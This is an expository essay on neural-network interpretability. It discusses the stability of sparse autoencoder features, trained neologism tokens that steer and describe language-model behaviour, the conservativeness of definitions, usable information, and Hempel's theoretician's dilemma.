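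Changing an SAE's size also changes its features. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger one had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these to the smaller SAE one at a time made its reconstructions more accurate in 628 cases, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Other features of larger SAEs seem to be combinations of simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE to rebuild the decoder directions of the first. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE's features accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions.

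An SAE's training goal can matter even more than its size. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes SAEs trained to preserve the network's final output instead of rebuilding the activations at one layer. SAEs trained this way from different random seeds learned very different features, although the outputs were about the same. Many different sets of features can apparently lead to the same output by different routes through the network, so preserving the output is not enough to identify the network's own variables.

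### When two dictionaries conflict

Suppose two SAEs define features by different formulas, one defining f₁, f₂, … and the other g₁, g₂, …. Each formula is an explicit definition of a new symbol, so adding all of them is conservative. They can't contradict each other, any more than a definition of "metre" can contradict a definition of "foot". Both sets of features can even satisfy the claim that the activations are exactly a sum of feature directions. For example, we can rebuild a₁ and a₂ perfectly from the two neurons' own directions, or from the directions for their sum and difference.

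A conflict arises when researchers present each list as an account of the model's own variables:

a quantity is one of the model's variables if and only if it is on the first list

a quantity is one of the model's variables if and only if it is on the second list

As with two probes that define the same word, these statements contradict each other if any quantity is on one list but not the other. The contradiction comes from "only if", since someone who claims just that f₁ is *a* variable of the model can accept that g₁ is one too. Similarly, "Einstein" and "scientist" can both be features of GPT-2, but they can't both be on a list of its smallest units if the first is partly made up of the second.

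We can sometimes settle such a dispute by examining the weights. If everything after the two-neuron layer depends only on a₁ + a₂, then changing a₁ − a₂ while keeping the sum fixed has no effect on the output, which is a good reason to treat the sum as the variable the model uses. If later neurons take many different weighted sums as input, there is a similar reason to treat each of them that way.

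### Realist and instrumentalist readings

A realist about features thinks a network has variables of its own, whether or not anyone finds them, and that a good SAE finds some of them. An instrumentalist thinks features are useful for describing and predicting a network, and that no further fact makes one accurate set of features the right one.

The realist can point to the half of GPT-2's features that nearly every SAE finds, and to their large effect on predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although automatic labels could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned. Song and colleagues argue mathematically that two dictionaries must be identical, except for the order and scale of their features, if both rebuild varied enough data exactly with at most k features on at a time, and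 if no two different combinations of k features in either dictionary give the same activations. On the realist's view, SAEs disagree because they are imperfect instruments. Where they agree only on a region of activation space, the realist can say that the region is real but the choice of directions within it is not.

The instrumentalist replies that real SAEs don't rebuild activations exactly, so the uniqueness result doesn't apply to them. Even if different SAEs agreed perfectly, the reason might be that they are all designed to use few active features, not that the network computes with the features they find. Paulo and Belrose accordingly treat an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing its size to suit the task. Instrumentalism explains why a coarse dictionary and a fine one can both be useful, but it also has to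 explain why trained networks yield so many more stable features than random ones. The natural answer is that trained networks' activations have more structure to describe, which concedes that a description can get that structure right or wrong.

The two readings support different conclusions about safety. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. For this to work, the realist's claim must be true and the list must be complete. Leask and colleagues found that smaller SAEs do not provide a complete list. An instrumentalist can still use a "deception" feature as a warning sign if it predicts lies well enough, but has no reason to think the model is honest whenever the feature is off.

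## Adding a new word to a language model's own vocabulary

When researchers call a feature "coffee", they add a word to their own language and leave the network unchanged. But a language model has its own vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, and researchers can add to that too. If we treat the old tokens as the base vocabulary and the model's predictions as theorems, we can ask whether a new token changes any prediction about text written in the old tokens, and whether old words can replace the new token.

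### What happens to the old predictions

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token, and starts by looking up the embedding of each token in the text. To add a token, a researcher adds a new embedding, collects examples that use the token, and adjusts only that embedding until the model predicts the examples well.

Adding a token that the model can take as input but not output is conservative in the sense that it leaves every probability on text without the token exactly the same. On such text, the model looks up the same embeddings and applies the same weights as before. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that this guarantees users the original model if they don't use the new word. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) reports that, in one test, training only the embeddings of made-up words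 did not increase prediction error on Wikipedia text.

If the model can also write the token, its old predictions change. At each step, the model computes a list of numbers **h** from the text so far and gives each token w the score **h** · **u**, where **u** is that token's list of output weights. The *softmax* function turns scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(score of w) / Z

Here exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and Z is the sum of exp(score) over all the old tokens. A new token with score s adds exp(s) to that sum, so the probability of w becomes:

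p′(w) = exp(score of w) / (Z + exp(s)) = p(w) · (1 − q)

where q = exp(s) / (Z + exp(s)) is the probability of the new token itself.

Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, and the new token then gets 0.1. The old probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.36. "Tea" is still 1.5 times as likely as "coffee", but its probability is no longer 0.6. We can recover the old value by conditioning on the next token being an old one, which gives 0.54/0.9, or 0.6.

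Adding the new word can change which of two texts makes an old word more likely, because q depends on the text. If "tea" has a probability of 0.55 after another text, where q is 0, then "tea" was less likely after that text than after the first one before the addition, and is more likely now.

An untrained token can do much more damage. In *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, Hewitt (2021) added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 with the software's default embeddings, which are close to zero. This gave the new tokens scores close to zero, while the old tokens had large negative scores, so nearly all the probability went to the new tokens. GPT-2 continued "Dogs are great because they are" with a string of "Aragorn" and "Frodo" tokens.

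Hewitt's remedy is to start the new word's embedding at the average of the n old embeddings. The new score s is then the average of the old scores, and the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. So exp(s) is at most Z/n, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the old scores, and the new word's probability q is at most 1/(n + 1). With 50,000 old tokens, each old probability falls by at most 0.002%.

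Training can raise q again, which is necessary for the model to use the word. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a small Qwen model with learned tokens for "wug" and "wugs". After "Yesterday I fed one wug. Today I fed three hungry", the model's most likely next token was "wugs".

### Words for human and machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that new words would help each refer to the other's. They accept that any concept may have a long description in existing words, but think it would be too cumbersome to use. They also hope new words will reduce confirmation bias. Researchers who call a neuron "sentiment" may assume it matches the human concept, whereas they would be more likely to check if the name were unfamiliar.

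They tried this with Gemma, an open language model. They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length requirements with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. They used another new word to request variety. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a hidden number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. With it, the guesses were much more varied.

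A third word was meant to reveal a concept of Gemma's own. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained the word to favour highly rated ones. When Gemma was later asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, it rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" this word. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused to give one. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest.

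Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more systematically on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For each of seven concepts, a stronger model answered 700 questions three times each while following an English instruction, such as to flatter the user. The researchers added "Give me a [new word] answer" to each question and trained the word's embedding to make the stronger model's answers more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to Gemma's usual answers. The embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, either "accurate" or "single".

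Each new word was scored on how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers it closed on new questions. For the word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2. The word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

### Putting a description in place of the word

Some new tokens can obviously be replaced by existing ones. GPT-2 splits "Frodo" into three tokens, "F", "ro" and "do", and a researcher could add one token for the whole name. *Token Distillation* (2025) trains such tokens to reproduce the internal representations that the old tokens produced, which makes each new token close to a true abbreviation.

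A word trained on examples has no such replacement, so Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what each word meant. Gemma's description of the word trained on wrong answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the word's training had included no descriptions. They asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. They then replaced the word with this instruction and measured the behaviour again, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. They did the same with single words that Gemma had offered as synonyms.

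| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Plug-in evaluation is an empirical test of eliminability. A new token would be fully eliminable if, for every prompt that contains it, some prompt using only old tokens produced the same predictions from the model. No experiment can check every prompt, and even two ordinary paraphrases rarely have exactly the same effect. Plug-in evaluation checks whether one replacement, in one kind of prompt, has about the same effect on one score.

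By that standard, most of the words are close to eliminable. Without the "like" word, the descriptions average 92% and the words 90%. This is not very surprising, since the training answers came from English instructions. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) tested such instructions on the model that had learned the words, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the word 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the word 69.2%.

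Good scores don't show that Gemma understands its own words. Each of the twelve questions also asked for an answer of the relevant kind, so Gemini could see the behaviour as well as read Gemma's description of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which Gemini may have noticed Gemma using often. But eliminability doesn't depend on who found the paraphrase or how.

A higher score doesn't show equivalence either. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, compared with 103% for the word, but it was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, but they are unlike the plausible mistakes someone might expect from the word.

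Behaviour can differ even when averages are equal. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a token for Llama 3.1 on 20 paragraphs about *hallucinations* (plausible but false answers), with the token replacing that word. They then used the token in an instruction not to generate hallucinations and asked the model 1,000 factual questions. It answered 17.6% correctly and 21.9% falsely, and did not answer the rest. When the prompt instead contained the ordinary word and all 20 paragraphs, the figures were 17.5% and 21.6%.

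But the two versions often differed on the same question. Cohen's κ was 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), which works out to the same outcome on about 64% of questions. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, but a paraphrase equivalent to the token would have to match it case by case.

### When the paraphrase does worse

If a paraphrase works less well than the word, that doesn't show the word has no equivalent, because the paraphrase may be a bad one. A correct definition may also do worse because the model uses it poorly. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 exactly when two bits differ, and asked them to complete another. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially more than adding the definition. The word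 and the definition are logically equivalent, but the models had presumably seen "XOR" in many worked examples during training. For the rarer word "XNOR", neither the word nor the definition helped.

Sastre and Rosá found a similar gap with *recasting*, in which a language teacher corrects a pupil by repeating the sentence in its right form. Llama recast 62% of the answers that contained mistakes when given a trained token, 17% when given the ordinary word "recasting", and 94% when given the word and its definitions. But the definitions also led it to "correct" 90% of the answers that had no mistakes, compared with 54% for the token. Replacing any of the three with another therefore changed how the model taught.

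Hewitt and colleagues trained the best candidate for a word with no ready paraphrase. It stands for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, and people have no obvious instruction for producing them. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt, though a good description might still have matched it.

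### Synonyms that only the model recognises

Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for words that work as paraphrases although no human reader would have chosen them. When asked for synonyms of the single-sentence word, Gemma produced "lack", along with an invented etymology in which the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for "a lack answer" still cut Gemma's average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

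"Synonym" is a loose description, since "lack" closed only about 65% of the gap, while the trained word closed almost all of it. But the example shows that a paraphrase can help control a model without explaining anything to a person. Someone who read "lack" in a list of meanings would probably not predict short answers.

Some suggested synonyms may reflect the embedding's starting point rather than what it learned. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as its synonyms. These had almost no effect. "Unique" and "unrivaled", which Gemma suggested for the flattery word, may have the same origin, although "unrivaled" made answers somewhat more flattering.

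Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found clearer evidence of this. They trained a word for reckless advice about extreme sports on three larger models, and also trained output weights so that the models could write it. With the word in place, the models were at least 93% accurate at recognising reckless answers and at comparing two answers. But when the researchers asked 90 times what the word meant, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and less often "risky" or "careless". Gemma most often answered "understand". OLMo most often answered "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of the starting word, "thing".

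The researchers' own English description, "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", could not replace the word either. On the questions used to train this word and a similar one for financial advice, the models were 75% to 100% accurate with the new words but 40% to 77% accurate with English descriptions. When used as an instruction before any further training, the sports description made reckless answers much more likely, while the new word had a small effect on Qwen and none on Gemma. The description was therefore worse than the word for recognising the behaviour but better for producing it.

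Models' descriptions of what they have learned can fail in other ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that models asked to put a learned prompt into words often give a generic instruction, such as to be a helpful assistant, or repeat the question. Park and colleagues' model used the invented words "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily" to describe its new word for child-friendly answers. The researchers suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word, which never appeared in the training answers.

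### The model's language and the researcher's

Labelling quantity 9463 "coffee" does not add a word to Llama's vocabulary. The label is never part of Llama's input, so it changes none of Llama's probabilities, whether it is right or wrong. If a researcher stipulates a name for the quantity, replacing that name with the quantity's formula in any statement gives a logically equivalent statement. There is no such guarantee for a trained word and its description, because the model processes both as text and may respond to them differently. The odd behaviour of "lack" is therefore not evidence that N cannot be eliminated.

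The experiments bear more directly on whether models have concepts that people lack words for, and Zhang and colleagues cite the position paper for the view that models do. Because the weights are frozen, a new word can only produce behavior that the old model was already capable of, given the right numbers as input. The method is much less reliable for teaching new facts. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on a 35-page article about a fictional tower in Montevideo, and Llama learned that the tower was a landmark there but gave made-up dates and a made-up height.

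However, the researchers chose the examples for nearly all of these words. A trained word may combine several things the model represents separately, so it need not correspond to a variable the model was already using or to any single SAE feature. Sastre and Rosá propose using SAEs to find which features a trained word affects.

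## How a definition can help without adding consequences

Researchers name features to understand and predict networks, and a name may help them even if it doesn't let them prove anything new about activations. A theory has many consequences that nobody has the time or computing power to derive. Researchers also make predictions that don't follow logically from their evidence, such as when they generalise from a sample. The proof that explicit definitions are conservative concerns only what follows by logic, so a definition could still help researchers derive consequences and generalise from evidence.

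### Shorter statements

Suppose the base language for the two-neuron layer has addition and multiplication but no exponents, and a researcher adds a chain of definitions:

h₁ = a₁ + a₂

h₂ = h₁ · h₁

h₃ = h₂ · h₂

Each later quantity in the chain is the previous one multiplied by itself. Replacing h₂ by its definition gives two copies of a₁ + a₂, and replacing h₃ gives four. Every further line doubles the number, so h₃₁, which takes 31 short lines to define, expands to more than a billion copies. Using the names, we can prove in one step that h₃₁ is never negative, because it is the square of h₃₀, whereas the same statement written without them is too long for anyone to read.

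A neural network is a chain of definitions, with each layer defined in terms of the one before. Take a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in each layer, where every neuron's formula uses all 1,000 numbers from the layer before. If we expand the formula of a neuron in layer 18 all the way back to the input, it contains at least 1,000¹⁸, or 10⁵⁴, references to inputs. If we instead give each activation its own symbol, 18,000 definitions of about 1,000 terms each cover all 18 layers.

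Mathematicians have met the same problem with the number 1. Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, estimated that writing out 1 in full in their system would take thousands of symbols (cited in Harrison, 1996, *Definitions and locutions*), but Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, gives the length as 4,523,659,424,929 symbols. Bourbaki's 1970 edition defines ordered pairs instead of taking them as basic, which raises the length to about 2 × 10⁵⁴.

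The growth comes from Bourbaki's definition of "some". In their system, "something has property R" is short for "R holds of the chosen example of R". The name of the chosen example contains R too, so each "some" copies R into itself, and nesting multiplies the copies. The length is therefore due more to this definition of "some" than to the number 1. Mathias also gives a definition of 1 in Bourbaki's system that expands to only 176 symbols.

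Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured how much entries grow when expanded in MathLib, a library of about 460,000 definitions and theorems for the proof-checking program Lean. They define an entry's depth as the longest chain of references from it down to Lean's basic terms. The median entry is about 50 to 120 tokens long at almost every depth, but its length when fully expanded roughly doubles with each level. The greatest depth is about 300 levels, and the entry with the longest expansion, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms.

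Names can shorten some expressions greatly but not others. Suppose we can write numbers only as sums of ones. Adding names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 reduces 999,999 from 999,999 symbols to 54, because we need nine of each name and nine ones. By contrast, the number of possible strings of letters grows exponentially with their length. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially, the names will always shorten some strings by no more than a fixed factor. They conclude that the mathematics people value is a small, unusually compressible part of all formally possible mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that AI systems exploring mathematics should look for such compressible areas, where results are most likely to be fruitful and explainable. Similarly, a name for a weighted sum shortens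 an account of a network only if the account uses that sum repeatedly.

### Removing names without the growth

Substitution is a wasteful way to remove a name. We can also state that h₃₁ is never negative as follows:

for every input there are numbers y₁, …, y₃₁ such that y₁ = a₁ + a₂, y₂ = y₁ · y₁, and so on up to y₃₁ = y₃₀ · y₃₀, and y₃₁ ≥ 0

This statement uses variables in place of the new symbols, and it has only one clause for each definition.

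In first-order logic, a variable can stand for a number but not for a predicate, so a chain of predicates needs a different method. Buss and Johnson (2010), in *The quantifier complexity of polynomial-size iterated definitions in first-order logic*, give an example about paths through a set of points, some of which have links between them. Suppose the links run both ways. Let T₀(x, y) mean that x and y are the same point or have a link between them, and define:

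Tₙ(x, y) if and only if, for some z, Tₙ₋₁(x, z) and Tₙ₋₁(z, y)

Then Tₙ(x, y) means that a path of at most 2ⁿ links joins x to y. The definition mentions Tₙ₋₁ twice, so expanding T₂₀ by substitution gives about a million copies of T₀. But we can write the same condition so that it mentions Tₙ₋₁ only once:

Tₙ(x, y) if and only if, for some z and every u, if u = x or u = y, then Tₙ₋₁(u, z)

T₂₀ now expands to a formula with a single copy of T₀ inside 20 layers of "for some" and "for every". The formula is short but hard to understand, because each layer depends on the choices in the layers outside it. Buss and Johnson show how to reduce the number of alternations between "for some" and "for every" from about n to about n/log n while keeping the formula's length polynomial in n. They also prove that a much larger reduction is impossible for chains of this kind in general.

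Avigad (2003), in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, extends the result from statements to proofs. An algorithm can remove the definitions from any proof in polynomial time, so the new proof is at most polynomially longer. The theory only has to prove that at least two things exist. (With only one object, "some" and "every" make no difference, so they can't save space.) The base theory of the two-neuron layer meets this condition because it includes the numbers 0 and 1.

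Definitions therefore never make first-order proofs exponentially shorter than the best proofs without them, although expanding definitions by substitution can cause exponential growth. The MathLib figures are for complete expansion, which also unpacks every earlier theorem a proof cites, so they aren't the lengths of the shortest possible proofs. But even polynomial growth can matter in practice, because cubing the length of a 100-line proof gives a million lines, more than anyone will read.

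Avigad proves a similar result for *Skolem functions*. If a theory proves that for every x some y has a certain property, a Skolem function assigns one such y to each x, without specifying which. In a theory that can represent any finite function as a single object, an algorithm can remove Skolem functions from proofs in polynomial time too. In pure logic, the known general methods for removing them can lengthen proofs exponentially or worse.

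### Information that a limited predictor can use

The data processing inequality implies that a feature can't carry more information about a target than the activations do. But mutual information measures what a predictor with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this ideal predictor with a restricted one.

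Their definition starts with a *predictive family* V, the set of rules that the predictor is allowed to use. Each rule r takes an input x and gives a probability r(y | x) to each possible value y of the target Y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the input X is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ r(y | x), over all rules r in V

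If no single rule achieves the lowest value, it is the limit that the rules can approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a predictor that receives no input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V must allow the predictor to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as mutual information. If V contains only linear rules that predict a number with a fixed spread of errors, usable information is the amount of variation that linear regression explains. Usable information is easier to estimate from a sample than mutual information, as long as V isn't too complex.

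Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. With unlimited computing power, anyone who knows the public key could work out the original message from the encrypted one, so both versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But an ordinary text classifier can predict the topic from the original and can barely predict it from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message therefore adds usable information about the topic without adding mutual information.

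An unrestricted predictor gains nothing from a feature because it can calculate the feature from the activations, but a restricted predictor may be unable to. If V contains only linear rules, a rule that calculates a ReLU and then applies a linear rule to the result is usually not in V. Giving such a predictor the feature provides the result of a calculation it could not have carried out.

### Exactly one of two neurons

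Suppose each of the two neurons in our layer is either on (1) or off (0), all four combinations are equally likely, and we want to predict whether exactly one is on. The feature f = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) is 1 when both neurons are on and 0 otherwise.

| a₁ | a₂ | Exactly one on | f | a₁ + a₂ − 2f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

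A linear rule on a₁ and a₂ outputs "yes" when w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b exceeds 0. The rule a₁ + a₂ − 0.5 gets the first three cases right, but it wrongly outputs "yes" when both neurons are on. No linear rule on a₁ and a₂ gets all four right. Such a rule would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to both be above 0, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would be above 0 too. But it would also need b and w₁ + w₂ + b to both be 0 or less, and these have the same sum. With f as a third input, the linear rule a₁ + a₂ − 2f − 0.5 gets all four cases right.

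The contrast is even sharper in terms of usable information. Let V contain the rules that turn a linear score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), of the answer "yes". The activations determine the answer, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it, but their usable information is 0. The two "yes" cases always have the same total score as the two "no" cases, so a rule can favour the right answer in some cases only by favouring the wrong answer just as strongly, in total, in others. Favouring the wrong answer lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by more than favouring the right answer equally strongly raises it, so the best rule in V gives every case a probability of one half.

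The same is true of the rule that gets three cases right. Its scores favour the right answer by 0.5 in each of those three cases and the wrong answer by 1.5 in the fourth.

Adding f to the activations raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, since the linear score can now make the right answer as probable as we like. Even f alone provides about 0.31 bits of usable information, more than the two activations provide without it, because the answer is certainly "no" when f is 1 and is "yes" two times out of three when f is 0. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because f's mutual information with the answer is also about 0.31 bits, less than the 1 bit in the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a target in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information about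 the target but little that is usable.

A nonlinear formula doesn't always help. For neurons that are either on or off, ReLU(a₁ − 0.5) is half of a₁, so a linear rule gains nothing from it. A feature that helps with one target may also be useless for another. If the target is whether the first neuron is on, a₁ already provides all the information, so adding f doesn't improve the prediction.

The definition of f is still conservative, but that depends on the base language. Someone whose language includes "greater than" can always eliminate f. A linear predictor can't, because it has only weighted sums plus an offset, and f isn't one of those. If it were, the first three rows of the table would require the offset and both weights to be 0, so f would also be 0 in the last row, which it isn't.

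A drawback of usable information is that we have to choose a target before measuring it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure, *epiplexity*, that doesn't need one. It is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. By this measure too, computation can create information, even if it only applies a fixed rule to data the observer already has.

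### The theoretician's dilemma

Long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder, philosophers asked why scientists need words like "electron" if the goal is to predict observations. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, presents an argument that they don't:

1. The terms and principles of a theory either serve their purpose or do not.
2. If they do not serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
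3. If they do serve it, they establish definite connections among things we can observe.
4. We could then state those connections directly, as laws that mention only observable things, so the terms and principles are again unnecessary.
5. Therefore the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued against explaining behaviour by inner states. He reasoned that if a stimulus determines the inner state and the inner state determines the behaviour, psychologists can leave out the inner state and study behaviour as a function of the stimulus. By the same argument, someone who only wants to know which outputs a network gives for which inputs doesn't need features, or even activations.

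The argument is clearly right about terms that have explicit definitions. Hempel's example is *specific gravity*, an object's weight divided by its volume. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is false of some heavy woods and of hollow iron spheres. "A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's" is true in these cases and for every liquid. Yet replacing "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume" gives the same predictions. Scientists made progress by finding the right quotient, and they could have used it without naming it.

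Many theoretical terms have no such definition. For example, the postulate about U, the network's coffee variable, leaves open whether U is true of some texts. But the logician William Craig proved in 1953 that we can do without these terms as well. His result, *Craig's theorem*, applies to any theory with a mechanical test for whether a statement is an axiom and whether a series of statements is a valid proof. If we divide such a theory's vocabulary into old terms and theoretical ones, there is another theory, also with a mechanical test for its axioms, that uses only the old terms and proves exactly the same statements in them.

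A computer can generate every valid proof one by one, and so produce a list S₁, S₂, S₃, … of all the theorems that contain only old terms. Craig uses "S₁", "S₂ and S₂", "S₃ and S₃ and S₃", and so on as the axioms of the new theory. Each axiom is equivalent to the theorem it repeats, and the number of repetitions gives that theorem's place in the list. To test whether "R and R and R" is an axiom, for instance, we generate the list as far as S₃ and check whether S₃ is R. If we used the theorems themselves as axioms, we might have no way to confirm that a statement is not an axiom, since it could always turn up later in the list.

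Hempel accepts Craig's theorem but thinks that using it to replace theories would be a bad way to do science. The new theory has infinitely many axioms, even when a few would do. For the coffee variable, one axiom is enough, namely that the network writes about a drink whenever the text mentions coffee. Craig's method gives that axiom along with an endless list of its consequences. Hempel quotes Craig's remark that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". A theory in this form would also be of little help in forming new hypotheses.

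### Inductive inference and white phosphorus

Hempel's main reply to the dilemma is that it misdescribes the purpose of a theory. Scientists do not only deduce observations from other observations. They also make *inductive* inferences, in which the evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and a theoretical term might be indispensable for these. His example is a small theory with two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30°C". It contains these statements:

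- White phosphorus smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin.
- White phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30°C.
- Anything with an ignition temperature of 30°C bursts into flame in air above that temperature.

The theory gives symptoms of white phosphorus, but no statement in it implies that anything with all of them is white phosphorus. The theory is therefore conservative over statements about smells, solubility, burns and flames. In any model of those facts, we can make the theory's three statements true by letting nothing be white phosphorus and nothing have an ignition temperature of 30°C, so Craig's method would leave only truths of logic.

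Now suppose a chemist finds a sample with all five symptoms. Each symptom also occurs in other substances, but since this sample has all of them, the chemist infers that it is probably white phosphorus. If it is, the theory implies that it will burst into flame in warm air. The chemist has used a theory with no observational consequences of its own to get from some observations to a prediction of another. If Hempel is right, even a conservative addition can lead to new predictions once we allow inductive inference.

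A researcher might reason about a network in the same way. If the model's coffee variable makes five different probes positive when it is on, and all five are positive for some text, the researcher may infer that the variable is on and predict its effect on the output.

The example doesn't show that explicitly defined terms such as N have the same power. Any statement about N is equivalent to one about a₁ + a₂, so evidence for one is evidence for the other, as long as equivalent statements always have the same inductive support. This principle is plausible but has an odd result. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a sheet of white paper would seem to support both. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman keeps the principle and argues that the result seems odd because we already know of many black things that aren't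 ravens, and this knowledge affects our judgment although it isn't part of the stated evidence.

### Objections to Hempel's reply

In Hempel's inference, the chemist first moves from some consequences of "this is white phosphorus" to the statement itself, and then from the statement to another of its consequences. Goodman shows that if both kinds of step were always allowed, every statement would support every other. For example, "this sample smells of garlic" follows from the conjunction "this sample smells of garlic and the moon is made of cheese", so it would support the conjunction. The conjunction also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so the smell of garlic would support that claim too.

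At least one of the steps therefore needs a restriction, and the phosphorus theory doesn't provide one. We could add a rival substance, "antiphosphorus", with the same five symptoms, that never ignites in warm air. The enlarged theory is still conservative, and the sample's symptoms fit both substances equally well, so the same pattern of inference now leads to contradictory predictions. A chemist would reject antiphosphorus because samples with these symptoms have caught fire in the past. But that evidence connects the symptoms directly to the flames, and it seems to support the prediction without using the word "phosphorus".

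The second step can also fail for a more general reason. Inductive support doesn't always pass from a statement to its consequences. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack. Learning that it is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/26. If it is the ace of spades, it is an ace, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13.

Hempel could reply that the chemist thinks "this is white phosphorus" is very probable, which is more than having some support for it. High probability does carry over to a statement's consequences, because they are at least as probable as the statement itself. But the chemist's probabilities must then make flames likely given the five symptoms. A critic can point out that this is already a connection between observations, and that someone who adopted it directly could make the same prediction without mentioning phosphorus.

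Another difference between deduction and induction makes it harder to dismiss theoretical terms. Hempel's proof that they are dispensable for deduction relies on an equivalence: a theory and an observation O₁ together imply O₂ exactly when the theory alone implies "if O₁, then O₂". Any deductive use of the theory therefore corresponds to a theorem in the old vocabulary. This equivalence fails for inductive support. "If this ticket wins, its owner will be miserable" is very probable when we read it as "either the ticket loses or its owner will be miserable", because the ticket will almost certainly lose. But if we learn that the ticket has won, we shouldn't expect its owner to be miserable. So a list of all the probable conditionals in the old vocabulary can't replace the theory for induction the way a list of its theorems can for deduction.

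Scheffler, Lehrer and Tuomela later defended versions of Hempel's claim, while Bohnert, Hooker, Stegmüller and Cornman opposed it. The claim may well be true, and on some accounts of induction theoretical terms are indispensable, whether we try to remove them by Craig's method or by Ramsey's. But the phosphorus example doesn't prove the claim, because it assumes an inference that the theory's critics have good reason to question.

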